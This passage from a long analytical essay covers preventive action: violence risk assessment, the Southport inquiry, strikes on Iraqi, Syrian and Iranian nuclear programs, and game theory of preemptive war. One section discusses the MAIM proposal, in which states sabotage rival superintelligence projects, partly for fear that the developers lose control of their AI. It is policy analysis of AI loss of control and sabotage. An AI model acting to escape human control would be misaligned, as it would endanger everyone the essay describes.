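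The test can also miss real attackers. The FBI investigated Omar Mateen in 2013 and 2014 and sent informers to talk to him after he boasted to coworkers of terrorist connections. It found no grounds for charges and closed the case. In June 2016 he killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando.

Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk propose that the government should need reasonable suspicion of criminal activity before it induces anyone to commit a crime. They also propose that courts ask how likely the defendant was to offend without prompting. That is the right question if the aim is to prevent attacks, but juries would find it hard to answer. The best evidence is probably what the suspect did before the first undercover contact, such as buying weapons, looking for explosives or scouting a target.

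### Behavioral threat assessment

In behavioral threat assessment, teams try to step in earlier, often before there is any crime to prosecute. Suppose a student tells a friend that the people in his class "will be sorry in May", and the friend tells a teacher. The school passes the report to a team that might include an administrator, a psychologist and a police officer. Each knows something the others don't. The teacher may have read a violent essay, and the officer may know that the family keeps guns.

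The team interviews the student and his parents and then goes through a list of warning signs. In this method, called structured professional judgment, the list ensures that the team asks about weapons, but the team weighs the answers itself instead of deciding the case by a total score. The team might then arrange counseling, settle a dispute with classmates and ask the parents to lock up their guns. If it finds a plan and a weapon, the police can arrest him.

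The Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) is a list of 18 indicators for assessing whether someone may carry out a lone terrorist attack. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) explains them. Ten describe a person's longer-term situation, such as a grievance, a failed career or rejection by an extremist group. The other eight are warning behaviors that suggest an attack may be near, including leakage (telling others about the intent to attack), preparation, a first act of violence, and signs that the person believes he has no other way out. Longer-term indicators alone warrant monitoring, but a single warning behavior is enough to justify active measures such as interviews and a safety plan.

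One of the eight, a direct threat to the target, has proved a poor guide. In a comparison of 33 attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had successfully managed, the attackers were less likely to have made a direct threat. A team that waits for one will therefore miss many of the most dangerous people.

### How accurate the tools are

Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of six tools. Only TRAP-18 had studies that compared total scores with later violence. There were four of them:

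| People studied | Number | Correlation between TRAP-18 score and violence |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist extremists | 80 | 0.64 |
| American anti-government extremists | 58 | 0.65 |
| Homeless people with severe mental illness | 44 | 0.82 |
| Attackers and other security concerns, various ideologies | 56 | 0.21 |

Together they give a correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be a perfect match. This is suspiciously high, because well-established tools for predicting other kinds of violence reach only about 0.4 to 0.5 after far more research. In the study of homeless people, the tool separated the violent from the nonviolent perfectly, but only two of the 44 people had been violent.

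The study of anti-government extremists gives the clearest error rate. TRAP-18 scores correctly classified 76 percent of the 58 people as violent or nonviolent and misclassified the other 14. About half of the group had been violent. The share is far smaller among people whom worried neighbors report to the police, so if the tool were wrong a quarter of the time there, most of the people it flagged would be harmless.

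All four studies also examined people when it was already known whether they had been violent, which makes warning signs easier to find. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, found 72 percent of the indicators in the man who killed 11 people in Pittsburgh in 2018, but they knew what he had done and what to look for. Guldimann and Meloy cite a study in which preparation was detectable in 93 percent of foiled plots and 72 percent of completed attacks, but foiled plots also tend to be better documented.

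Assessors may agree less in everyday use. When two researchers applied another tool, ERG22+, to the same 50 cases, their agreement was 0.93, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. When 33 trained practitioners used it on two cases, their agreement was 0.59 on one and 0.47 on the other. If practitioners disagree this much, a suspect's rating depends partly on who assesses him. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues still consider the tools useful as checklists but advise against basing important security decisions on them alone.

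### Why prevention is hard to prove

A better study would assess people first and then wait to see who attacks, but no responsible team would watch a person it considers dangerous and do nothing. If the team steps in and no attack follows, it cannot tell whether it prevented one or the person was harmless. Guldimann and Meloy call this a paradox of the profession.

Counting attacks does not help much either, because there are so few. Suppose a country averages two lone attacks a year and introduces a program that halves the number. Over five years, the expected total would fall from ten to five. But even if the program did nothing, there would be about a 7 percent chance of five or fewer attacks, and other things would have changed in the meantime.

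Researchers can more easily test whether threat assessment changes how schools treat students than whether it prevents shootings. In a randomized trial of 40 Virginia schools, published by Dewey Cornell and colleagues in 2012, students who had made threats were more likely to receive counseling and less likely to face long suspensions if their school used threat assessment. These results are worthwhile, particularly for the many students who never meant their threats, but they do not show that the program prevented a shooting.

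### The Southport attack

On July 29, 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls with a knife at a children's dance class in Southport, England, and injured ten other people. British authorities had known for almost five years that he was dangerous. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026) set out what they knew:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | At 13, he repeatedly took a knife to school, intending to use it | The local council did not learn of his intention until after the December attack |
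| December 2019 | He went to his former school with weapons to kill a pupil, and hit another with a hockey stick | A youth court order; forensic mental health services closed his case without a structured risk assessment |
| 2019 to 2021 | His new school reported his interest in massacres and terrorism three times to Prevent, Britain's program against radicalization | Prevent closed all three cases |
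| March 2022 | Police found him on a bus with a knife, and he said he wanted to stab someone | No arrest |
| July 2024 | His parents learned that he was collecting weapons and still meant to attack someone | They told nobody, for fear of losing him to care or custody |

The bus incident was probably the best chance to stop him. The two trainee constables who dealt with it knew very little about his past. The inquiry concluded that officers with an adequate understanding of his history would have arrested him. They would then probably have searched his home and learned of the seeds he had bought to make the poison ricin and the terrorist material on his computer.

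They did not know partly because each agency held only some of his records. When he changed schools that same month, the old school sent his file to the new one, where nobody opened it until after the attack. Scattering records this way makes a dangerous person look much less dangerous. Suppose each of three unrelated incidents is ten times as common among future attackers as among other troubled teenagers. Knowing about one of them should raise an agency's estimate of the odds of an attack tenfold, and knowing about all three should raise it a thousandfold.

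Even the agencies that recognized the danger did not treat it as their responsibility. Prevent was looking for terrorists, and the attacker had no clear ideology. Children's services concentrated on harm to him rather than the harm he might do to others. Several agencies also attributed his violence to his autism and did not look for other explanations. The inquiry described a "merry-go-round of referrals, assessments, case-closures and 'hand-offs'", and called the failure to take ownership of the risk its most important finding. It judged that the attack would very probably not have happened if suitable arrangements had been in place from December 2019.

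Such a case is harder to judge at the time than in hindsight. Prevent received nearly 7,000 referrals in the year to March 2024, and almost none of those people will kill anyone. A better checklist might not have helped much, as none of the 20 studies that Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues reviewed included children or adolescents. But few of the people referred can have attacked a schoolmate and then told the police, while holding a knife, that they wanted to stab someone. He had already done enough for the police to arrest him, whatever a risk tool might have predicted.

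The inquiry recommended that one agency or structure should take charge of young people who present a high risk of serious harm, and left the form it should take to a second phase. *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* (Merrick, 2026) reported from that phase in October. The inquiry heard that local councils need guidance on people prone to violence, so that they no longer have to decide first whether someone is a potential terrorist.

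## Destroying a weapons program before it produces weapons

A state needs years of work, thousands of people and large industrial plants to build nuclear weapons. Rivals who find the plants can bomb or sabotage them, as Israel and the United States have done in the Middle East since 1981. Governments strike this early because they fear what the target could do once it has the weapons.

### The commitment problem

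War destroys things that both sides want, so two states should do better by agreeing on the split that war would probably produce. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can offer its rival a generous deal today, but it cannot credibly promise to keep the deal once it is strong enough to demand a better one. The rival may prefer to fight while it can still win.

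Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war this way. Suppose two states are arguing over a province that yields $1 billion a year, and each values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's. The province's present and future income is then worth $10 billion. A war would give the winner the whole province but destroy a fifth of its value, leaving $8 billion. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning, so fighting now is worth $5.6 billion to it and $2.4 billion to the weaker one. Keeping the peace would save them a combined $2 billion.

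Next year the weaker state will have a nuclear weapon, which will raise its chance of winning a war to 70 percent. From then on it will accept no deal worth less than $5.6 billion, which leaves $4.4 billion for its rival. The most the weaker state can offer for peace now is all of this year's income plus that $4.4 billion from next year, together worth $4.96 billion today. The stronger state can expect $5.6 billion from fighting, so it attacks, even though both sides know the war will waste $2 billion.

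If *R₁* is what fighting is worth to the rising state now, *R₂* what it will be worth next year, *δ* the discount (here 0.9) and *S* what the two states save by not fighting, Powell's condition for war is:

δR₂ − R₁ > S

In the example, the left side is $2.64 billion and the right side is $2 billion. If the weapon raised the rising state's chance of winning to only 60 percent, the left side would be $1.92 billion and a deal would be possible.

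Slower shifts can also cause war if they last long enough, according to *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015). If the weaker state's chance of winning rose by 20 percentage points a year for two years, neither year's rise alone would meet Powell's condition. But waiting would be worth at most $5.46 billion to the stronger state, so it would still attack.

### When rivals cannot see the program clearly

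In the example, the weaker state gets its weapon whatever anyone does. Real states decide whether to build one, and *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) showed that this changes the result. If everyone would see a program, a state knows that starting one will bring an attack before the weapon is ready, so the threat of preventive war is enough to deter it and keep the peace.

A state that can hide a weapons program may hope to surprise its rivals with a finished weapon, and rivals who know this may attack without conclusive evidence. If rivals never attacked on suspicion, states could safely build in secret, but attacking on suspicion would be pointless if no state ever did so. Some states will therefore take the risk of building in secret, and some strikes will hit states that were not building anything. Debs and Monteiro found that mistaken attacks become more likely as preventive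 war becomes more effective, because a reliable strike with few losses for the attacker is worth making on weaker evidence.

Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* points out that Iran would call its nuclear program peaceful whether or not it was, so its denials are weak evidence. Inspections can help by making the program easier to see, which makes both secret weapons and mistaken attacks less likely.

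### Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli F-16s destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Israel attacked before the reactor started running because bombing it later could have released radioactive material. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* counts the raid as a success by Israel's own standard, since it destroyed the reactor.

The attack's longer-term effects were mixed. *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer's study using new Iraqi sources, concluded that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. Within months, Saddam Hussein released a leading physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention to run it. The attack also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route, enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain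 an explosive chain reaction, and buildings for it are easier to disguise than a reactor. The program was grossly inefficient, but ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

A strike can speed up a program if the target responds by working harder. Suppose a state needs eight more years at its present pace, and a strike adds four years of work. If the state then doubles its pace, it finishes in six years, two years sooner than without the strike. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, said that the program's staff grew from 400 to 7,000 after the raid, although former colleagues have called him unreliable.

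Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done with the reactor. French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it, so he could hardly have made plutonium for a bomb without expelling them or being caught. In 2004, Dan Reiter of Emory University challenged the raid's reputation as a success, according to the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The raid's defenders can reply that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

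The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended Iraq's nuclear weapons program. When the bombing began, American planners had only two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later found more than 20, according to the Gulf War Air Power Survey, a Pentagon study.

### Syria's reactor and Stuxnet

Israel destroyed another reactor on September 6, 2007, at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence officials later said North Korea had helped build it and it was nearly finished. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. He declined, partly because his intelligence agencies had low confidence that Syria had a weapons program. They were sure the site was a reactor, but they had found no plant for extracting plutonium.

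Israel did not publicly admit the attack until 2018. Its silence made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, to avoid retaliating. Syria cleared the site, and there is no public evidence that it built another reactor. The civil war that began in 2011 would have made rebuilding very difficult in any case.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Natanz in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The worm infected the equipment that controlled the centrifuges and changed their speed until some broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges around that time.

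American officials estimated that the sabotage had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Skeptics noted that Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered and kept growing. The attack killed nobody and did not start a war. But once engineers knew how the worm worked, they could remove it and guard against similar attacks.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. In 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Both countries argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

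The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when the attacks began, including 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent uranium-235. By the agency's measure, those 440.9 kilograms are enough for ten weapons if enriched further to about 90 percent. Enriching natural uranium to 60 percent takes roughly 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, so a state that has kept such a stockpile needs only a small plant to finish enriching it.

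The strikes apparently did not destroy the stockpile. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that between 265 and 287 kilograms of uranium were still buried in tunnels at Isfahan and up to 80 at the Fordow plant, with the rest at Natanz. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports these figures and adds that the uranium is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks. Iran could move them without heavy equipment if it could get into the tunnels.

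The strikes destroyed plants that Iran would need for later steps toward a bomb. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) lists among them plants that prepare uranium for enrichment and plants that turn it into the metal a bomb requires. Israel also killed leading nuclear scientists.

Estimates of the delay differed widely at first:

| When | Who | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
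| June 2025 | Trump and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu | The sites or the whole program destroyed |
| June 2025 | Early US intelligence report | A delay of a few months |
| Later in summer 2025 | US intelligence agencies | Nine months to a year to build a bomb, up from three to six months before the strikes |
| May 2026, after two months of renewed war | US intelligence agencies | No change |

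Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, called the leak of the early report treasonous, according to Fortune (2025). Slattery, Landay and Banco of Reuters reported the later estimates, citing sources who had seen or knew of the assessments. These estimates imply that the 2025 strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a weapon.

The United States and Israel attacked again on February 28, 2026, but American forces concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, told Slattery and colleagues that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs. Killing scientists may have caused delays not counted in the estimates. David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, argued that killing experts can destroy practical know-how, even though bombs cannot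 destroy knowledge.

### What inspectors could no longer see

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but the bombing started that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

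Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures that September but canceled them in November. In February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic around the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, and Iran refused to let anyone check. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) described the situation in June as a near-total loss of monitoring. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr in the quarter before the IAEA's November meeting.

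This loss offsets some or all of the delay. Before the strikes, inspectors visited the enrichment plants regularly and would probably have noticed within weeks if Iran had started making weapons-grade uranium. Other governments would then have had most of the three to six months Iran needed at the time to react. Iran would now need nine months to a year, but if foreign spies took eight months to notice, governments would have only one to four months left, less than before.

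i24NEWS's *CIA chief* (2026) reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe said on December 5, 2026, that the United States knew where the uranium was. If he is right, the absence of inspectors matters less to Washington. But nobody outside the government can check his statement, and American agencies were also confident about Iraq's weapons in 2002 and were wrong.

The uranium remained in Iran at the end of 2026. RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026) reports that large-scale fighting had mostly stopped, but the US naval blockade continued. Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike Pickaxe Mountain, another underground nuclear site, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

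Iran's intentions may also have changed. In mid-2026, Western officials thought Iran was more likely to try to build a bomb in secret than it had been before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War*. This would fit what happened in Iraq after Osirak, but the officials were judging secret plans and could easily be wrong.

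### When strikes bought time

Osirak dominates the debate, but it is only one case. *Attacking the Atom* (2011), by Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann, examined attacks on nuclear facilities in war and peace and found that some had delayed the target's program, but under conditions that other attackers could not count on. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* also looked at cases in which governments considered an attack, and noted that actual attacks are relatively rare. The cases are too few and too different for anyone to calculate a reliable success rate.

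| Attack | What it destroyed | What survived | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | A reactor that had not started running | Scientists and money | A larger secret program, but no bomb by 1991 |
| Iraq, 1991, with later inspections | Most of the enrichment program | Scientists | No new nuclear program |
| Syria, 2007 | A nearly finished reactor | No other known reactor | No known attempt to rebuild |
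| Iran, Stuxnet | About 1,000 centrifuges | Most centrifuges, uranium and engineers | Output soon recovered |
| Iran, 2025 and 2026 | The known working enrichment plants | Probably most of the 60 percent uranium | Inspectors lost track of the uranium |

Attacks had the most lasting results when the program depended on something the attacker could find and the target could not easily replace. Syria, for example, had one reactor and had relied on North Korea to help build it. Attacks also worked better before the target had made the dangerous material, because a country can hide a few dozen cylinders of uranium in a tunnel overnight, which it cannot do with a reactor.

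Attacks also worked better when something else kept the target from rebuilding. In Iraq after 1991, inspections, sanctions and military defeat together did this. Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers reduced its stockpile of enriched uranium without an attack, because Iran shipped most of it to Russia. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran began to build up its stockpile again.

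International Security's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that states with advanced nuclear skills may respond to an attack by intensifying their programs, and that driving a program underground can give the attacker a false sense of security. Iran has been enriching uranium for about two decades, so its engineers can rebuild much of what they lose. An attacker might have to strike again every year or two, each time against better-hidden targets.

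### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applied similar reasoning to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They were worried about a state racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

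They argue that such a project would threaten other states whether or not the state running it kept control of its AI. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might give the state enough of a military advantage to dominate its rivals. For example, an AI that could locate every nuclear submarine would leave those submarines open to attack. This is an extreme form of the commitment problem, because no promise made beforehand would bind a state that had become so powerful.

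Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt the AI's training, attack the data center's computers or power supply, or, as a last resort, destroy the building with missiles. If every state expects sabotage, none has much to gain from starting such a project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

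To keep the arrangement stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities and let others see what happens inside them. This transparency is crucial if Debs and Monteiro are right that the threat of attack keeps the peace only when rivals can see the program.

### The objections to MAIM

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's AI projects. Satellites can show a data center's size and cooling equipment, but not whether its chips are running an ordinary chatbot or training something much more capable. A better training method might also produce a breakthrough at a site that looks no different from dozens of others. Spies could miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for a threat.

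Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argue that deterrence can work without perfect knowledge of a rival's project, and that a leading project would be hard to hide from foreign spies. Spies could plausibly discover that the project exists, but it is harder to learn how close it is to success, and the timing of any sabotage would depend on that knowledge.

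A state could also spread its computing over many sites. Suppose it has ten data centers and needs any three to continue. If a saboteur has an 80 percent chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, he has a 68 percent chance of disabling at least eight, which would stop the project. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced AI chips through shipping records, inventories and location checks built into the chips. They intend this mainly to keep chips from terrorists and smugglers, but it would also make a rival's hidden sites easier to find. Tracking would work less well against a country that makes its own chips.

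Even destroying every data center might come too late. A trained model is a set of files that fits on a few hard drives, so its owner can keep copies elsewhere and run them on other chips. Like Iran's uranium, it takes a huge industrial effort to make but is easy to move. Sabotage would therefore be most effective before training is finished, when there is the least evidence that the model is dangerous.

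In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that the red lines are unclear. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves step by step, and there may be no particular model that clearly justifies an attack. One possible red line is what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors. But research can be automated gradually, so governments would have to agree on how much automation is too much.

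Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments can make the lines clearer by talking to one another, and that the alternatives are worse. The original proposal itself lists setting thresholds and watching rivals' projects among the "wicked problems", which have no clear boundaries or purely technical solution.

Past attacks on nuclear programs are a poor guide to how a nuclear power would respond to AI sabotage. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States attacked them, while the United States and China, the most likely targets of AI sabotage, have large arsenals. A government whose training runs were failing might also blame a rival for an ordinary software fault. The proposed escalation ladders could reduce these risks, but only if both sides understood them the same way and each believed the other would stop at the lower rungs.

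## How fear of being attacked first causes war

Two states that would both prefer peace can still go to war if each thinks the other may be about to strike and whoever strikes first will do better. Each then has a reason to strike at once. This fear is more immediate than the commitment problem, which can lead a state to attack because its rival will be stronger in a few years.

The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may shoot in self-defense because he thinks the householder is about to shoot, and the householder may shoot in self-defense because he has guessed that the burglar thinks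 this.

### A game between two peaceful states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to strike or hold fire, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the result for the state that is choosing.

| | The other holds | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | −10 |
| Strike | −2 | −6 |

Suppose two states each choose whether to strike or hold. If both hold, neither loses anything. If only one strikes, it loses 2 and the other loses 10. If both strike, each loses 6. Neither state has any reason to attack a rival that will certainly hold, because even a successful surprise attack leaves it worse off than peace. But a state that expects to be attacked does better by striking too, since it loses 6 instead of 10. If the other state will strike with probability *p*, holding loses 10*p* on average and striking loses 2 + 4*p*, so striking is better when *p* is more than one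 third.

This is the same rule that applies to any strike on uncertain evidence, *p* > *C*/(*C* + *L*). Here *C* is 2, the cost of striking a state that would have held, and *L* is 4, the extra loss from holding when the other strikes. A larger first-strike advantage makes *C* smaller and *L* bigger, so a weaker suspicion is enough to start a war:

| Result of striking first | Result of being struck first | Strike if the other's chance of striking exceeds |
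|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 | Never strike |
| −5 | −7 | 83% |
| −4 | −8 | 67% |
| −2 | −10 | 33% |
| −1 | −11 | 17% |

### How small doubts grow

Schelling found that fear does not build on itself if both sides calculate coolly and each knows how likely the other is to attack through madness or by accident. Fear then either changes nothing or makes war certain. In his example, a side strikes first only if it sees more than a one-third chance of being attacked. If the chance of a mad or accidental attack is 20 percent on both sides, neither strikes, because each knows that the other has made the same calculation. If it is 40 percent on one side, the other side strikes, and the first, expecting this, strikes too.

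Imperfect warning systems make fear build gradually. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for an attacking plane, or the reverse. A frightened government will tell its crews to react to weaker evidence. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival more to fear. Suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake when it is calm, and this chance rises by half a percentage point for every percentage point of risk that the other side will attack. Each side's risk rises to 7.5 percent, then 8.75, and levels off at 10. If the chance rises by nine-tenths of a point instead, the risk heads toward 50 percent, and both sides will attack deliberately once it passes one third.

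Doubts about a rival's motives can do the same. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) study two leaders who each know their own cost of aggression but not the other's. To see how their argument works, suppose that attacking a peaceful rival costs the average government 2, as before, but that the true figure could be anything from a cost of 4.2 to a gain of 0.2, all equally likely. (The loss when both strike varies by the same amount.)

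Each government then faces about a 5 percent chance that its rival will attack in any case because it would gain from doing so. Governments whose own cost is below about 0.3 strike too rather than accept that risk, which raises the chance of an attack to 11 percent. Slightly more peaceful governments then strike out of fear, and the chance climbs to 19, 31, 46, 68 and 97 percent, until every government strikes. The spiral can stop earlier if some governments would not strike even if they were sure of being attacked.

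Much smaller doubts can also lead to war. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two sides that have almost perfect information about the value of peace, but neither knows exactly what the other has seen. A government on the borderline between holding and striking must then treat its rival as about equally likely to do either. In a game like this one, peace therefore survives only if the threshold for striking, the probability of being attacked at which a government would strike first, is above one half. Peace would survive with a threshold of 67 percent but not with a threshold of one third.

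Fear can also keep the peace. In *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, Baliga and Sjöström (2009) contrast this kind of game with chicken, in which the best response to an aggressive rival is to back down. If each side lost 12 instead of 6 when both struck, a state that expected an attack would lose less by holding back.

### Three preemptive wars

The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) that preemptive wars almost never happen, whereas the theory suggests that they should be fairly common. According to Betts's *Striking First: A History of Thankfully Lost Opportunities* (2003), Reiter counted only three in the past century: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967.

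The outbreak of war in 1914 fits the theory most closely. Germany's war plan required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilizing its army. When Russia mobilized that July to support Serbia, Germany attacked France, even though Russia had given assurances that it was not acting against Germany. Historians still argue about how much Germany acted out of fear and how much out of ambition.

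In 1950 American forces were advancing through North Korea toward the Chinese border. China feared that they would go on to attack it, so it attacked them preemptively. Betts thinks the Americans almost certainly would not have attacked China.

The 1967 war began after a three-week crisis. In May, Egypt asked United Nations peacekeepers to leave the Sinai Peninsula, moved tens of thousands of troops in and closed the Strait of Tiran to Israeli ships. On June 5, the Israeli air force destroyed about 80 percent of Egyptian, Syrian and Jordanian warplanes while they were on the ground. Betts considers this the only one of the three wars in which striking first was clearly right. Israel's borders made it vulnerable to an invasion, and it could not keep its reservists away from their jobs for long without wrecking the economy.

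Kurtulus (2007), in *The Notion of a "Pre-emptive War"*, disputes that Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt was preemptive. He argues that a preemptive war requires an acute crisis with both sides on high alert, roughly equal offensive strength, and offensive weapons that an enemy could destroy. In his view, the crisis had eased by the last week of May. Egypt's most effective armored division had taken up defensive positions, and the Egyptian vice president was due in Washington on June 7. Kurtulus also argues that Israel's aircraft were not vulnerable to an Arab attack, so Israel was under no pressure to use them before losing them.

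The Israeli cabinet nevertheless declared that the Arab armies were deployed for "a multi-front attack that threatens Israel's existence". A government planning an ordinary surprise attack might have said the same, so the declaration is weak evidence of what the ministers believed. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol later said he would have pressed for war sooner if Washington had not sent messages urging restraint. Israel's ability to wait suggests it did not expect an attack within hours. The war counts as preemptive if the cabinet sincerely expected an attack soon, but it is much less certain that Egypt was about to launch one.

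### Why there have been so few

Reiter's explanation is largely political. A state that strikes first may lose allies and be blamed for the war, as Israel feared in 1973. If that blame lowers the payoff by 3 in the worked game, striking first has a payoff of −5 instead of −2, and the threshold rises from 33 to 56 percent. Betts adds that governments can seldom tell whether a rival is mobilizing to attack or to defend itself, so they are rarely confident enough to strike.

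A third explanation, from Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, is that the advantage of striking first seldom exceeds the cost of fighting. When the advantage is smaller than the cost, some settlement exists that both sides prefer to war. The advantage still reduces the number of such settlements, so it may contribute to wars that nobody would call preemptive.

*Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* classifies 29 percent of the 79 major interstate wars since Napoleon's time as preemptive or preventive. This doesn't contradict Reiter, because the figure combines the two kinds, and Betts notes that most governments that attack without immediate provocation think of their war as preventive.

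Preemptive wars may also be rare because governments have worked to prevent them. Cold War strategists were especially concerned with avoiding conditions that could lead to a mistaken preemptive attack. A list of past wars cannot show how many others these precautions prevented. The danger is serious even if such wars are rare, since one of Reiter's three cases was the First World War. Betts thinks the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when American nuclear bombers were on hair-trigger alert, could have turned out as badly or worse.

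### Making it safe to wait

The most direct remedy is a force that can survive a surprise attack and strike back. If both sides have one, striking first gains little and being struck first does less harm. In the worked game, changing the result of striking first from −2 to −5 and the result of being struck first from −10 to −7 would raise the threshold from 33 to 83 percent.

Schelling showed that when each side fears being attacked first, larger arsenals can be safer than small ones. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack, and each missile fired at it has a 50 percent chance of destroying one of its own. If the country has 200 missiles, an enemy needs slightly more than 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it has 400, the enemy needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. So if both sides have 200 missiles, either needs only a few more to destroy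 the other's ability to deter it, but if both have 800, it would have to triple its arsenal, which would be hard to hide. Schelling called this example too simplified to be a strong argument for arms races.

He wanted both superpowers to have missile submarines for the same reason. He wrote that the United States had to look for ways to detect Soviet submarines but should hope that no such ways existed. The most dangerous weapons are those that can destroy an enemy's missiles but would not survive an attack themselves, because their owner has to use them before being attacked or lose them.

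More warning time also helps, as long as governments don't gain it by reacting to weaker evidence. They can keep missiles farther from each other's territory and improve their radar. Schelling suggested that a rich country might pay to improve its enemy's warning system, since a false alarm there could destroy both. President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal of 1955 would have let each superpower photograph the other's bases from the air to check that it was not preparing to attack. A government whose forces can survive an attack can also ignore a doubtful warning until it knows more.

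Baliga and Sjöström show that talking can reduce this fear if truly aggressive leaders are rare, even though a government planning an attack will also profess peace. In their model, the most peaceful and the most aggressive leaders both send friendly messages. Those in between, who are easily frightened into striking, prefer to send hostile messages because they can then learn from the exchange what the other side will do. Since their hostile messages identify them, fear can no longer spread through them to the peaceful leaders, who can risk trusting a friendly message. Real leaders may not follow such a delicate convention. Outsiders can also use messages to increase the fear, and could do so with a forged attack like Olympic Destroyer, which contained false clues pointing to North Korea.

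A promise of outside help can also reduce the fear of being attacked first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that peacekeepers who would arrive only after fighting had begun can still make war less likely, because they limit what the victim of a surprise attack would lose. But if the victim could have retaliated effectively, the promise can make war more likely, because the peacekeepers would also cut that retaliation short.

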